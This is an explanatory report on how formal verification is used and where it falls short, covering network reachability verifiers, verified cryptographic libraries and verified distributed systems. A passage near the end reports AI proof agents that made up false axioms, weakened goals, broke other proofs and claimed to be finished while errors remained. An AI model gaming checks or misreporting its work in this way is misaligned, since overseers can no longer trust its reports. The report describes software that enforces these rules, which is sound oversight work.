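A "reachable" answer comes with a path that anyone can check, but an "unreachable" answer depends on the solver having no bugs. Zelkova's engineers faced the same problem. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) presents a tool that generates and verifies proofs of MonoSAT's "unreachable" answers. The tool succeeded on a set of hard "unreachable" queries that AWS had collected from production over several weeks. Those queries are proprietary, so outsiders can repeat the experiment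 only on synthetic ones.

### Why a connection fails

Customers often have the opposite problem, two machines that should be able to communicate but can't. A result of "unsatisfiable" alone is little help to them. Since December 2020 AWS has sold VPC Reachability Analyzer, which uses Tiros to find a path between two points or explain why there is none. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, describes the method. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the tool looks for a minimal set of settings whose removal would make it satisfiable. It first tries removing only settings that the customer can change, such as a firewall rule, and leaves AWS's fixed rules in place.

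Suppose a machine without a public address cannot reach the internet. The tool may report a path blocked by both a firewall rule against outbound traffic and the missing public address. If the customer does not want to give the machine a public address, she can ask for a path through an address-translating gateway, which shares its own public address with the machines behind it, and learn that this path lacks only a route. Tools that follow a real packet stop at the first obstacle, so with such a tool she would have fixed the firewall before learning that she was opening the wrong path.

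In a random sample of 1,000 queries with the answer "unreachable", the analysis produced a complete blocked path for 63 percent and a partial one for 7 percent. Most of the rest concerned networks with no connection between them, which AWS handles separately. Of the complete paths, 60 percent had one obstacle and 97 percent had at most three. The solver took an average of 2.1 seconds to determine each answer and another 0.3 seconds to generate the explanation.

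### What the verdict leaves out

According to Bayless and colleagues, Tiros is complete for the networking features it supports, meaning that if a path exists, Tiros will find it. The documentation, AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*, shows that this support has important limits. The tool builds a model from the configuration and does not examine live traffic. The model stops at the virtual machine, so "reachable on port 22" means only that the network's settings let the packet through. There may be no program listening on that port, or the machine's operating system may drop the packet. The tool also ignores whether the servers behind a load balancer are working. For TCP connections that cross a transit gateway, a hub that joins several networks, it analyses only the outbound direction, so the replies may not get back.

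These gaps can make a broken connection look sound, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. Gaps that can make a "not reachable" verdict wrong are worse. Reachability Analyzer considers only IPv4 addresses, so a machine that also has an IPv6 address may be open to the internet over IPv6 without the tool detecting it. The tool does not report connections that arise from traffic mirroring, which copies a machine's packets to another destination. It also does not support some kinds of firewall rule, such as lists of domain names, though it adds a message to the result when it finds one.

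### One large check or many small ones

Microsoft's SecGuru is narrower in scope than Tiros. It compares the packets a device's rules admit with those they should admit, much as Zelkova compares two policies. Backes and colleagues point out that SecGuru does not handle reachability across a whole network.

For that, Microsoft built the Reality Checker for Data Centers, or RCDC, which Padhye and colleagues describe alongside SecGuru. Its local checks of routers' forwarding tables can add up to a global guarantee if the network has a regular layout. Imagine a data centre with three layers of switches. Each rack of servers has a switch, a middle layer connects the racks in each group, and a top layer connects the groups. The rules could be:

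- A rack switch sends packets for other racks up to the middle layer.
- A middle switch sends packets for its own group down to the right rack, and all others up.
- A top switch sends each packet down to the group that contains its destination.

If every table satisfies its rule, a packet travels up at most twice and down at most twice before it arrives. Each check involves only one table, so thousands can run in parallel, and a failed check identifies the faulty switch.

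RCDC starts from the tables that routers have already computed, so it needs no model of how they compute them. But it can find an error only after the configuration has gone live. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains that Alibaba wanted to catch errors before then. Alibaba's global network also lacks the regular layout that makes data centres easier to verify. In 2020 it joined tens of data centres on four continents, had hundreds of routers from several vendors, and underwent thousands of updates a month.

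### Predicting what routers will do

Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, predicts the routing tables that a proposed configuration will produce. Routers on the network send announcements to their neighbours about which addresses they can reach, and each router picks the best route from those it receives and passes it on. Hoyan simulates this process and attaches to every announcement a formula for which links must be working for the announcement to arrive. This lets it cover equipment failures without running a new simulation for each one.

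Ye and colleagues give an example with four routers. Router D needs a route to some machines behind router A. Link 1 joins A to C, link 2 joins A to B, link 3 joins B to C, and link 4 joins C to D. If a₁ means "link 1 works", and so on, then D has a route exactly when this formula is true:

(a₁ and a₄) or (not a₁ and a₂ and a₃ and a₄)

The first half of the formula is the direct route through C, and the second is the detour through B that C uses if link 1 fails. The solver Z3 finds the smallest number of failures that makes the formula false. Here that number is one, because D is cut off whenever link 4 fails. To keep the formulas short, Hoyan discards any condition that requires more failures than the operators want to consider. It checked all routes and all pairs of devices in about 12 minutes with no failures, and in about four hours with up to three failures.

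In one planned upgrade, operators meant to change the priority number of manually set routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers, which prefer the route with the lowest number. On two old routers, someone had given learned routes the number 30, so the upgrade would have silently disabled the manual routes there. Hoyan found the problem before the operators made the change. In Hoyan's second year of use, Alibaba's rate of network incidents caused by updates fell by more than half.

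### The same command on different routers

Hoyan's predictions were poor at first. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of predicted routes that matched the routers' real tables, and for half of the network's address blocks, accuracy was 50 percent or lower.

The main cause was that vendors implement the same protocol differently and do not publish the details. For example, a route carries a list of numbers identifying the networks it has passed through, and some of these numbers are private, for internal use only. The command "remove-private-AS" deletes all the private numbers on one vendor's routers, but on another's it stops at the first number that isn't private. Vendors also differ on whether a device admits a packet that matches none of its firewall rules. This difference potentially affected 87.5 percent of Alibaba's devices, so a proof that assumes the wrong default can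 be wrong about almost any path.

One way to avoid the model is to run the vendors' own software in virtual machines. Ye and colleagues could not get that software for every device, and they cite a cost of $100 an hour to emulate a single data centre, so they decided to correct the model instead. Hoyan continuously compares its predicted routes with those on the real network, and a mismatch means the model is wrong somewhere.

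The fault is often far from where it shows. In one case, Hoyan predicted that the last of four routers in a row would accept a route, but the router rejected it because the route lacked a required tag. The second router, from a different vendor, had removed all tags by default, though its ordinary routing table looked normal. Hoyan therefore compares every attribute of a route at every step and reports the first difference, which narrows the search to around ten lines of configuration. An engineer then writes a patch for the model of that vendor's routers. The patches for the eight main differences were 13 to 66 lines long.

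Six months later, Hoyan's predictions were completely accurate for 95 percent of address blocks. Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to incomplete input data. They have not proved Hoyan's algorithms correct, but they report no false alarms or missed errors in the most recent year. This evidence covers only situations that have occurred on Alibaba's network, so a vendor's quirk that no current configuration triggers goes undetected until somebody uses that feature.

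### Testing the verifiers

*Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches for such hidden errors. The program generates router configurations, gives them to a verifier and to real Cisco or Juniper router software, and compares the resulting routing tables. It counts any difference as a bug in the verifier.

There are far too many possible configurations to try them all. For each number in a configuration, such as the cost of a link, Metha tries only the minimum, the maximum and one value in between. It then chooses tests so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For a network of four routers, this took 1,794 tests at about two minutes each. When a test reveals a difference, Metha removes settings and repeats the test until only the ones responsible remain. Metha found 20 bugs in the open-source verifier Batfish, while the same number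 of random configurations exposed only 3. Most of the random configurations made no sense as networks, so the routers had nothing to compute.

Over several days of testing with various set-ups, Metha found 62 bugs in three tools:

| Tool | Bugs | Crashes | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| NV | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| C-BGP | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all 59 of theirs. Silent errors are more serious, because the tool returns a normal-looking answer that may be false. In one of Birkner and colleagues' examples, a company wants to isolate a zone with critical infrastructure, so the router of every other zone is supposed to block traffic to it. Somebody forgot the rule in zone 10, whose router also contains a leftover command that merges many routes into one. Under certain conditions, this command makes a router discard traffic that has no more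 specific route. Batfish wrongly treated those conditions as met, so it predicted that the router would discard zone 10's traffic and reported the critical zone as isolated, although on real routers the traffic gets through.

The counts do not measure how often a verifier gives its users wrong results. Metha is designed to combine features that a given company may never use together, and a bug affects an operator only if her network triggers it. But one or two settings were enough to trigger every bug it found, and several bugs involved common features.

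### Working with an imperfect model

*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that most errors in Batfish's model came from router behaviour that no vendor had documented. Differences between software versions, which are often blamed, rarely caused trouble. For instance, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's announcements with a rule set that nobody has defined, and the manual does not specify whether the router will then accept everything or nothing. By 2019 Batfish's developers were building small test networks containing such mistakes, running real router software on them, and comparing the results with Batfish's. They repeat the comparisons every day to check that changes to Batfish have not broken anything. They also compare the results of two independently written analysis engines.

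Brown and colleagues do not claim that this makes the model correct, but they argue that it doesn't have to be, because even a model with bugs can find serious errors. Many useful checks, such as whether two machines have the same address or whether a configuration refers to a missing rule set, hardly depend on how routers compute routes. In another case, an engineer changing a network's connection to its internet provider thought that two devices needed new settings, but after several rounds with Batfish she found that ten did. An engineer can check any error the tool reports, so a false report wastes some of her time at worst. The argument is much weaker when the tool reports no errors, as the company with the isolated zone would have discovered.

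Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. On the largest of eleven real networks, with 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, Batfish can build its model and answer 100 reachability queries within five minutes on a laptop. Beckett and Mahajan had already argued in *Putting network verification to good use* (2019) that the main bottleneck was ease of use. Brown and colleagues give the example that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" could mean that all of A must reach all of B, that some of A must reach all of B, and so on. A complete search also finds violations that don't matter, such as packets with forged sender addresses, which the network should drop. Batfish now offers narrower queries with sensible defaults, and shows a packet that gets through next to one that doesn't. At many companies, though, the exact change doesn't exist until an engineer types it into a router, so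 it can't be verified beforehand.

Alibaba has continued to measure how well its model matches the network. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2024 the network had more than 2,000 routers and Hoyan's simulation ran on many servers. *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents another distributed verifier, for networks with more than 10,000 switches. Yuan and colleagues classified the causes of the inaccurate predictions they found between September 2022 and March 2023. Differences between vendors accounted for only 6 percent, although the team discovered 16 new ones. More than half came from the monitoring systems that supply Hoyan's picture of the network, which missed routes, recorded traffic volumes wrongly or had an outdated map of the links. A verifier's trusted base includes these systems too, and they can fail at any time.

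Alibaba now trusts Hoyan's model enough that when engineers install equipment from a new vendor, they treat its prediction as correct and look for faults in the router. The share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration has fallen from 56 percent to 5 percent, and Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Hoyan. The remaining cases involve settings that Hoyan does not model.

Even with an accurate model, a verifier checks only the properties that operators specify. In one case, an operator wanted traffic for a list of IPv6 addresses to leave through a different internet provider, and Hoyan verified that it would. But Hoyan's traffic simulation also showed that the links to the new provider would be overloaded, so the operator added a second requirement that all other routes stay the same. That check failed because the operator had typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix",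 which made that vendor's routers apply the change to every IPv6 address. The first check had passed because the listed addresses were among those that moved.

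## What has been proved about cryptographic code, and what was left out?

Unlike network operators, engineers who verify cryptographic code seldom have to work out what correct behaviour is, because a standards body has already published it, usually as step-by-step pseudocode. The code that runs on real machines looks quite different because programmers rewrite the pseudocode for speed, and they often make mistakes when they do. Verification engineers usually prove that the fast code returns what the standard prescribes for every input, a property they call functional correctness.

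### A remainder without a division

ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard, does much of its arithmetic modulo 3,329, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3,329. Division is slow, so programmers avoid it. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a simplified version of the trick:

1. Multiply x by 1,290,168.
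2. Drop the last 32 bits of the product, which divides it by 2³² and rounds down.
3. Multiply the result by 3,329 and subtract that from x.

The constant is 2³²/3,329, rounded up, so the first two steps approximately divide x by 3,329. If x is 5,000, the product is 6,450,840,000, and step 2 reduces it to 1. Step 3 then gives 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671, the correct remainder.

Rounding always makes the estimated quotient a little too large, so for some x it could reach the next whole number. The product 3,329 × 1,290,168 exceeds 2³² by 1,976, which makes the estimate too large by (x × 1,976)/(3,329 × 2³²). A quotient that isn't whole is at least 1/3,329 below the next whole number, so the method works as long as x × 1,976 is less than 2³², which holds for every x up to about 2.17 million. It first fails at x = 2,173,836, where step 2 gives 653 instead of 652 and step 3 subtracts a number larger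 than x.

Ho and colleagues prove a narrower claim: if x is less than 6,658 (twice 3,329), the function finishes without an error and returns the remainder. Their tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into a Lean function that makes every step that could overflow explicit. Three facts then remain to be proved: the second multiplication does not overflow, the subtraction does not go below zero, and the result is the remainder. Lean proves all three automatically. The limit on x is a precondition, so the proof of any function that calls this one must show that x is less than 6,658.

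Such errors still reach users of other libraries. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-10512* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL's code for X25519, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. X25519 works modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so its numbers need 255 bits, and the code stores them in 256. In the last reduction, a carry could spill into the spare bit, which the code did not clear. The two parties could then end up with different keys. An attempt to prove the code functionally correct would have failed at that step.

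### Amazon's proofs in continuous integration

Amazon uses its own implementation of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, in many of its services. The implementation is called s2n, and the team verified three parts of it: a random number generator, the sequence of messages that opens a connection (the handshake), and HMAC, a code that lets a receiver check that a message came from someone with the right key and that nobody altered it. The standard defines HMAC in one line:

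HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

K is the key, m is the message, and H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of its input. The strings opad and ipad are fixed, ⊕ combines strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The code in s2n is longer, partly because it must accept a message in pieces as they arrive over the network.

Three proofs connect that code to a security property. The first is a cryptographic proof that, under some assumptions about the hash function, nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random bits. The second shows that feeding in a message piece by piece gives the same result as HMAC's one-line definition. Both use the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The third shows that the C code matches the piecewise description. It uses the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), a Galois tool that turns C code into formulas for SMT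 solvers.

Only the third proof has to stay valid as programmers change the code, and since November 2016 it has run automatically on every proposed change to s2n. Over about a year the proofs ran 956 times, and the team had to update them by hand only three times. They rarely need updating because the solvers work out the details again on each run, so a programmer can rewrite the inside of a function without changing the proof. The team also puts deliberate mistakes in copies of the code to confirm that the proof fails. The HMAC proof took about three months of work. The handshake proof took eight and revealed a bug in s2n.

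The automation limits coverage because SAW unrolls loops, so each run checks only one message length, and TLS messages can be 16,000 bytes long. To keep the wait to about ten minutes, the team checks 108 combinations of six message lengths, three key lengths and six hash functions, chosen to exercise every branch in the code. The team describes this as short of a full proof. The HMAC proof also assumes the hash function code is correct. According to Ho and colleagues, Apple met a similar limit when it used SAW on ML-DSA, a signature standard, and relies on testing for arbitrary message lengths.

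AWS-LC is Amazon's general-purpose cryptographic library. AWS describes its proofs as covering "portions of" the library, and its May 2024 slides give the scope for each algorithm (AWS, 2024). For example, the proof for one kind of digital signature applies to Intel-type processors that have certain extra instructions. The properties proved also vary. For ML-KEM, Amazon's engineers proved that the core assembly routines compute the right values. For the C code around those routines, they proved only that it stays within its memory and that its integers do not overflow, which would still be true if the code returned the wrong key.

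The large-number arithmetic in AWS-LC comes partly from s2n-bignum, a collection of assembly routines that Amazon verified with the theorem prover HOL Light. The proofs cover the machine code itself, so they don't depend on a compiler being correct.

### Generated code and written code

Most academic projects instead generated the code together with its proof. Project Everest wrote its HACL* library in a subset of F*, a language for writing programs with proofs, and a special compiler turned 245,000 lines of F* into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Fiat-Crypto generates only routines for modular arithmetic. A developer chooses a prime number and a type of processor, and a proof in Rocq covers the routines generated for every such choice.

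This makes the mathematics easier, but Ho and colleagues write that engineers distrust generated code and worry that they could never own or change it. If they edit the C by hand, the proof no longer covers it, because the proof is about the source code from which the C was generated. EverCrypt packages HACL* with verified assembly code and picks the fastest version for each processor, but its adopters commonly took the algorithms and kept their own unverified code for choosing between them.

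Microsoft's engineers write the Rust code in SymCrypt as they normally would, and the proof comes afterwards. Aeneas can translate the code into Lean without memory or pointers because Rust's rules prevent two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. By September 2026 the team had verified 16,680 lines of Rust. The SHA-3 and ML-KEM parts are released in SymCrypt, while others, such as ML-DSA, are still experimental. The verified version of ML-KEM encrypts and decrypts keys 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as Microsoft's older C code, but the experimental code for SHA-2, another family of hash functions, is up to 40 percent slower.

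| Code | Where people use it | What happens when the code changes |
|---|---|---|
| s2n | Amazon services, including S3 | Proofs rerun on every proposed change |
| AWS-LC | Many Amazon services | An automated workflow reruns the proofs of the verified parts |
| HACL* | Firefox, Python, WireGuard | Its developers rerun the proofs on the F* source, and adopters receive C |
| Fiat-Crypto | Google's BoringSSL | Developers generate new code, and adopters receive C |
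| SymCrypt (Rust) | Windows, Azure Linux | AI agents and engineers repair the Lean proofs |

Verifying existing code also exposes its bugs. SymCrypt's SHA-3 code can produce its output in several parts. If one part ended partway through a 64-bit word, the code overwrote some bytes of the next part just after writing them. The proof failed in Lean for that case, and the AI agent working on it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. The SymCrypt team had independently found the same bug by comparing the code's output with another implementation's.

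A worse bug was in an implementation of FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A short function should return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers are equal and 0 if not. It first computes a number that has a 1 in each of the 16 bit positions where any pair differs. It then subtracts 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifts the result right by 8 bits, and keeps the last 8. For equal lists, 0 − 1 wraps round to 32 ones, and the answer is 255. But if every position has a difference, the number is 65,535. Subtracting 1 and shifting by 8 also leaves 255, so the function reports the lists as equal. The shift should have been 16 bits. The mistake was dangerous because the comparison protects the secret key against tampered messages. Lean proved the corrected function right without help.

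### What a reader still has to trust

Ho and colleagues list their trusted base in unusual detail. It includes the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's kernel, and two of Lean's compiled proof procedures. It also includes every program that calls the verified code, since a caller can violate a precondition.

Fast cryptography depends on special processor instructions, some of which carry out a whole round of encryption at once. Rust has no mathematical definition of them, only references to the manufacturers' manuals, so the team wrote its own descriptions of 133 low-level operations. For 122 of these, it transcribed the manual's pseudocode into ordinary Rust, which can run alongside the real instruction to check whether the results agree. The other 11 are axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. If the team misread a manual, Lean would accept a false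 theorem about the code.

The Lean version of each standard has to be right as well. The team follows the published pseudocode line by line, even where a neater version would make the proof easier, so that a reviewer can compare the two. It also runs the Lean version on the standard's official test values and proves properties that the standard should have, for example that ML-KEM's decryption fails only with negligible probability.

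None of this is evidence that the standard itself is secure. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography, but said they saw no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that neither these agencies nor NIST, the standards agency, has named the algorithms. If one of them has verified code, the theorem about that code will remain true even if an attacker can read the messages.

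A program can also use perfect cryptography and then write the key to a log file. Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *The Secrets Must Not Flow* for the AWS Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that includes encrypted remote sessions. They spent less than three person-months verifying, by hand-guided proof, the 1 percent of the code that carries out the session protocol. They then used an automatic analysis of the whole program to show that secrets do not influence what the other 99 percent writes or sends. Together, the proof and the analysis establish that the session keys stay secret from an attacker who controls the network. This guarantee is much closer to what users care about than functional correctness is, but it still assumes, among other things, that separate threads do not interfere with each other's data.

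### Correct answers that leak through timing

Functional correctness concerns the values that code returns. An attacker may instead measure how long the code takes or which parts of the processor's memory cache it touches. The SymCrypt theorems exclude all such side channels.

Amazon had to deal with a timing weakness as soon as it released s2n in late June 2015. In an older TLS mode called CBC, each encrypted record contains a message, its HMAC and some padding. The receiver removes the padding and computes the HMAC of what remains. Hash functions work on fixed-size blocks, so slightly less padding can mean one more block to hash, which takes slightly longer. An attacker can tamper with records and time the rejections to learn about the decrypted contents. The s2n programmers knew about this attack, called Lucky 13, and had the code hash the padding too, to even out the work. *Lucky 13 in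 Amazon S2N* (Birr-Pixton, 2015) reproduces an email warning Amazon on 1 July that this did not guarantee an equal number of blocks.

A second defence, a random delay of up to ten seconds after any error, was too coarse to hide the difference. In *Lucky Microseconds*, Albrecht and Paterson combined the two weaknesses into an attack that could recover the whole plaintext in some settings. Three outside security reviews before the release had not prevented the attack. AWS replied that a practical attack would be very difficult, but that it preferred to be cautious because attacks only improve. This happened more than a year before the proofs began to run, so no theorem had failed.

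In 2018, Ronen, Paterson and Shamir's *Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure* showed how to attack fully patched versions of s2n and three other libraries by watching the processor's cache. The HMAC proof was running on every code change at the time, but the proofs would not have caught the problem because the HMAC code was returning the right values. The path through the libraries' code still depended on secret data, and the libraries only masked the effects. Versions whose path did not depend on secret data withstood the attacks.

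Even code written in that stricter way depends on the compiler. RustSec (2024), a database of security advisories for Rust, describes a case in curve25519-dalek, a library for the same family of curves as X25519. After a subtraction, one function may have to add a constant back. To hide whether this was necessary, the programmers made the function always perform the addition, using a mask to turn the constant into zero when there was nothing to add. The compiler inserted a branch to skip the unnecessary additions, which brought the timing difference back but left every result correct.

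Microsoft looks for such leaks in the compiled program with random tests and symbolic execution, which Ho and colleagues call informal protection. Programmers can instead prove that code is correct and resists timing attacks by writing it in Jasmin, a language close to assembly. Signal uses code from this project, but each Jasmin program runs on only one type of processor.

### The dispute over libcrux

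Firefox, Signal and OpenSSH use libcrux, a partly verified Rust library developed by the company Cryspen. In late 2025 a bug in libcrux prevented some machines from decrypting messages in Signal's new quantum-resistant protocol. In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, of the consultancy Symbolic Software, publicly reported further defects, and by June *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) listed thirteen in libcrux and a related library.

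Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One was a message counter that could wrap round to zero, which makes the program encrypt two messages with the same one-time number and can expose their contents. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that bugs in unverified code were the usual pattern. He wrote that HACL* had needed two corrections to its specifications over nine years, while most of its bugs were in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that came with the generated code. He added that no bugs had been found so far in libcrux's verified code.

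Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), a reply published the same day, reported three errors in the material for ML-KEM. The simplest concerns decompression, which the standard defines as rounding 3,329 × y / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do this by adding half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, to the numerator before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula just above it. For d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 832 where the standard gives 0. Another error was a lemma that values up to 4,095 always fit in a single bit.

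The Rust code was right in all three places, so Bhargavan's sentence about the verified code is literally true. But correct code cannot match a wrong specification, so a proof should have failed on the first day. Nobody noticed because Cryspen's build settings "admitted" the modules concerned, meaning the verifier accepted their proofs without checking them. The verifier skipped some modules because they were slow to check, and no automated run in the repository ever turned those checks on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed correctness as proved. These settings contradict Bhargavan's earlier statement that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it. This does not show a weakness of proof in general.

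 The checker never got the chance to object.

The fourth error in specification or proof code was a wrong definition of multiplication for ML-DSA. It undermined proofs about code for AVX2, a set of fast Intel instructions. Separately, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) rates a flaw in libcrux's ML-DSA code at 8.2 out of 10 for severity. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's library and found the same types of failure in both, but found that the projects differ greatly in how well they document the limits of their proofs and in whether they run those proofs.

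Cryspen has since changed some of its practices. In its *Security Policy*, it promises a public advisory for every release that fixes a bug, starting in February 2026. The policy still describes libcrux as pre-release. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post written firmly in support of Kobeissi.

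In April, Symbolic Software (2026) examined hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*. Its researchers wrote insecure variants of four algorithms that passed ordinary tests and went through hax without a warning, even though the resulting F* differed from the Rust. These examples show why the translator is part of the trusted base, since a mistranslation can go unnoticed. They are not evidence of further bugs in libcrux, because the researchers created them deliberately.

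### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the main objection to verifying cryptographic code was the labour it took. Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM, the transform it uses to multiply polynomials quickly. They now estimate that formalising, implementing and verifying another whole algorithm would take about a week of an AI agent's time and a few days of human review. Agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for the project, at a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. One of these proofs shows that ML-KEM's random sampling always finishes. The code draws 12-bit numbers and discards any that are 3,329 or more, so in principle it might run forever. In less than an hour, the agent wrote a 1,400-line formalisation of a published argument that rules this out.

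*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, CryptoProver, produced a new proof of curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The library's original verifiers had reported that their effort took three people five months of focused work.

Sun and colleagues warn against dividing one number by the other. The five months are calendar time, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The 11.4 hours began only after people had supplied a great deal:

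- the statements of what each public function must do
- a trusted library of definitions and arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms
- the division of the work into parts, and the order in which to prove them
- the software that supervised the agent

They had also tuned that software on this library, which they chose partly because a human proof was available for comparison. They still expect the software to greatly reduce human effort, but their figures do not measure this. In a second test, which avoids some of these problems, CryptoProver verified a previously unverified implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 in 15 minutes and for $4.14, once people had written the specification. That proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. The omission matters because bugs do occur in processor-specific code. On 29 November 2026, for example, RustSec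 listed an arithmetic bug in curve25519-dalek's code for AVX-512, another set of fast Intel instructions.

An earlier version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues audited the result and found that eleven of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false. One amounted to claiming that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The prompt had forbidden both practices, but no program enforced those rules. A program did enforce a third rule, against changing the specification, and that rule held in all 451 rounds of work.

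The final system therefore uses software to check every such rule. It rejects any round in which the agent adds an axiom, weakens a specification, breaks another module or looks up the old proof in the project's history. Without these checks and the rest of the supervising software, a run with the same language model cost $1,117, and the model reported that it had finished when seven errors remained. Ho and colleagues likewise found that agents still try to get proofs accepted by using unsound assumptions or weakening goals. In their project, agents may not edit specifications or axioms while working on proofs, and people review the main theorems. The formal versions of the standards and instructions come to 2,827 lines, about one for every 44 lines of proof.

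## Why do systems with proofs still fail?

A system with a proof can still fail if the specification is wrong, the model leaves out something the real system does, the checker has a bug, or the unproved code or hardware around it malfunctions. It can also fail because engineers changed it after the proof. All five have caused real failures, some much more often than others.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

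A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers agree on updates by following a set of rules called a protocol, and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

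The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code and documentation, listed what each system assumed, and tried to break those assumptions. One of their test programs duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made the operating system return spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

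| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server discards its old snapshot before the new one is safely on disk |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allows a repeated request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool accepts a program even though the prover has crashed |

In all 11 cases in the first row, the verified part relied on something its surroundings did not provide. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. Suppose Ann posts "no date yet" and then replaces it with "Friday at six", and Ben replies "I'll come". If the network delivers Ann's first update again, the server applies it again, and Carl sees Ben's reply next to "no date yet". Chapar's proof rules out such mix-ups of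 cause and effect only in its model, where no packet arrives twice.

One of the 11 bugs could crash a server. It was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified source. A function called itself once for every missing log entry, and it ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few for reliable percentages. But the faulty connecting code, specifications and scripts typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what each proof assumed to be correct. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

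### A specification copied from old code

When Amazon replaced the engine that grants or refuses each request to AWS, the new engine had to behave exactly like the old one, quirks included, because customers' policies depended on that behaviour. No published standard described it in full, so the team wrote a specification based on the old Java code and its documentation. They proved 52 lemmas about the specification, for example that a deny statement always overrides an allow statement. They then proved that a fast new implementation matches the specification on every input.

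That proof could not justify the switch because it compared the new engine with the team's description of the old one, not with the old engine itself. To test the description, the team ran an early version and the old engine on generated requests, which exposed 13 differences. Throughout 2023, AWS also ran the new engine as a "shadow". Both engines evaluated the same live requests, but only the old engine's decisions took effect. The team started with 0.1 percent of requests and gradually raised the share to 100 percent.

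*Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* reports seven mismatches from this stage, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the proofs, reasoning that a policy change takes seconds to spread through the cloud. But if a policy allows access until 12:00:00.500 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700, the old engine refuses it. Without milliseconds, both times are 12:00:00, so the new engine allows the request, even though its code provably matches the specification.

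The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live requests, about as many as AWS handles in twelve days. Rare disagreements are still possible. If the engines disagreed on 3 requests in every 10¹⁵, a random sample of that size would contain no disagreement about one time in twenty. At a billion requests per second, that rate of disagreement would mean a wrong decision about every four days. After the launch, AWS ran the old engine as the shadow for a month and again found no difference.

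### What proof and testing each found in Cedar

The new engine's Java code comes from the verified source by automatic translation. For the policy language Cedar, AWS instead writes the production code by hand in Rust, keeps a separate formal model in Lean, and compares the two on millions of random inputs. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list the bugs that each method found:

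| Method | Bugs | Where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | Validator |
| Random comparison of the model with the Rust code | 10 | 6 in the authorizer, 4 in the validator |
| Random tests of the Rust code alone | 11 | 8 in the parser and formatter, 3 in the validator |

(The validator checks in advance that a policy can't cause certain errors when it runs, such as reading an attribute that does not exist.)

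The totals, 4 for proof and 21 for testing, are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because eight of the bugs were in the parser and formatter, which have no formal model to prove anything about. Several of the ten mismatches were also not plain coding errors. In one, the model itself wrongly rejected "::", a valid part of an IPv6 address. In another, one version measured the length of a text in bytes and the other in characters, and the team removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

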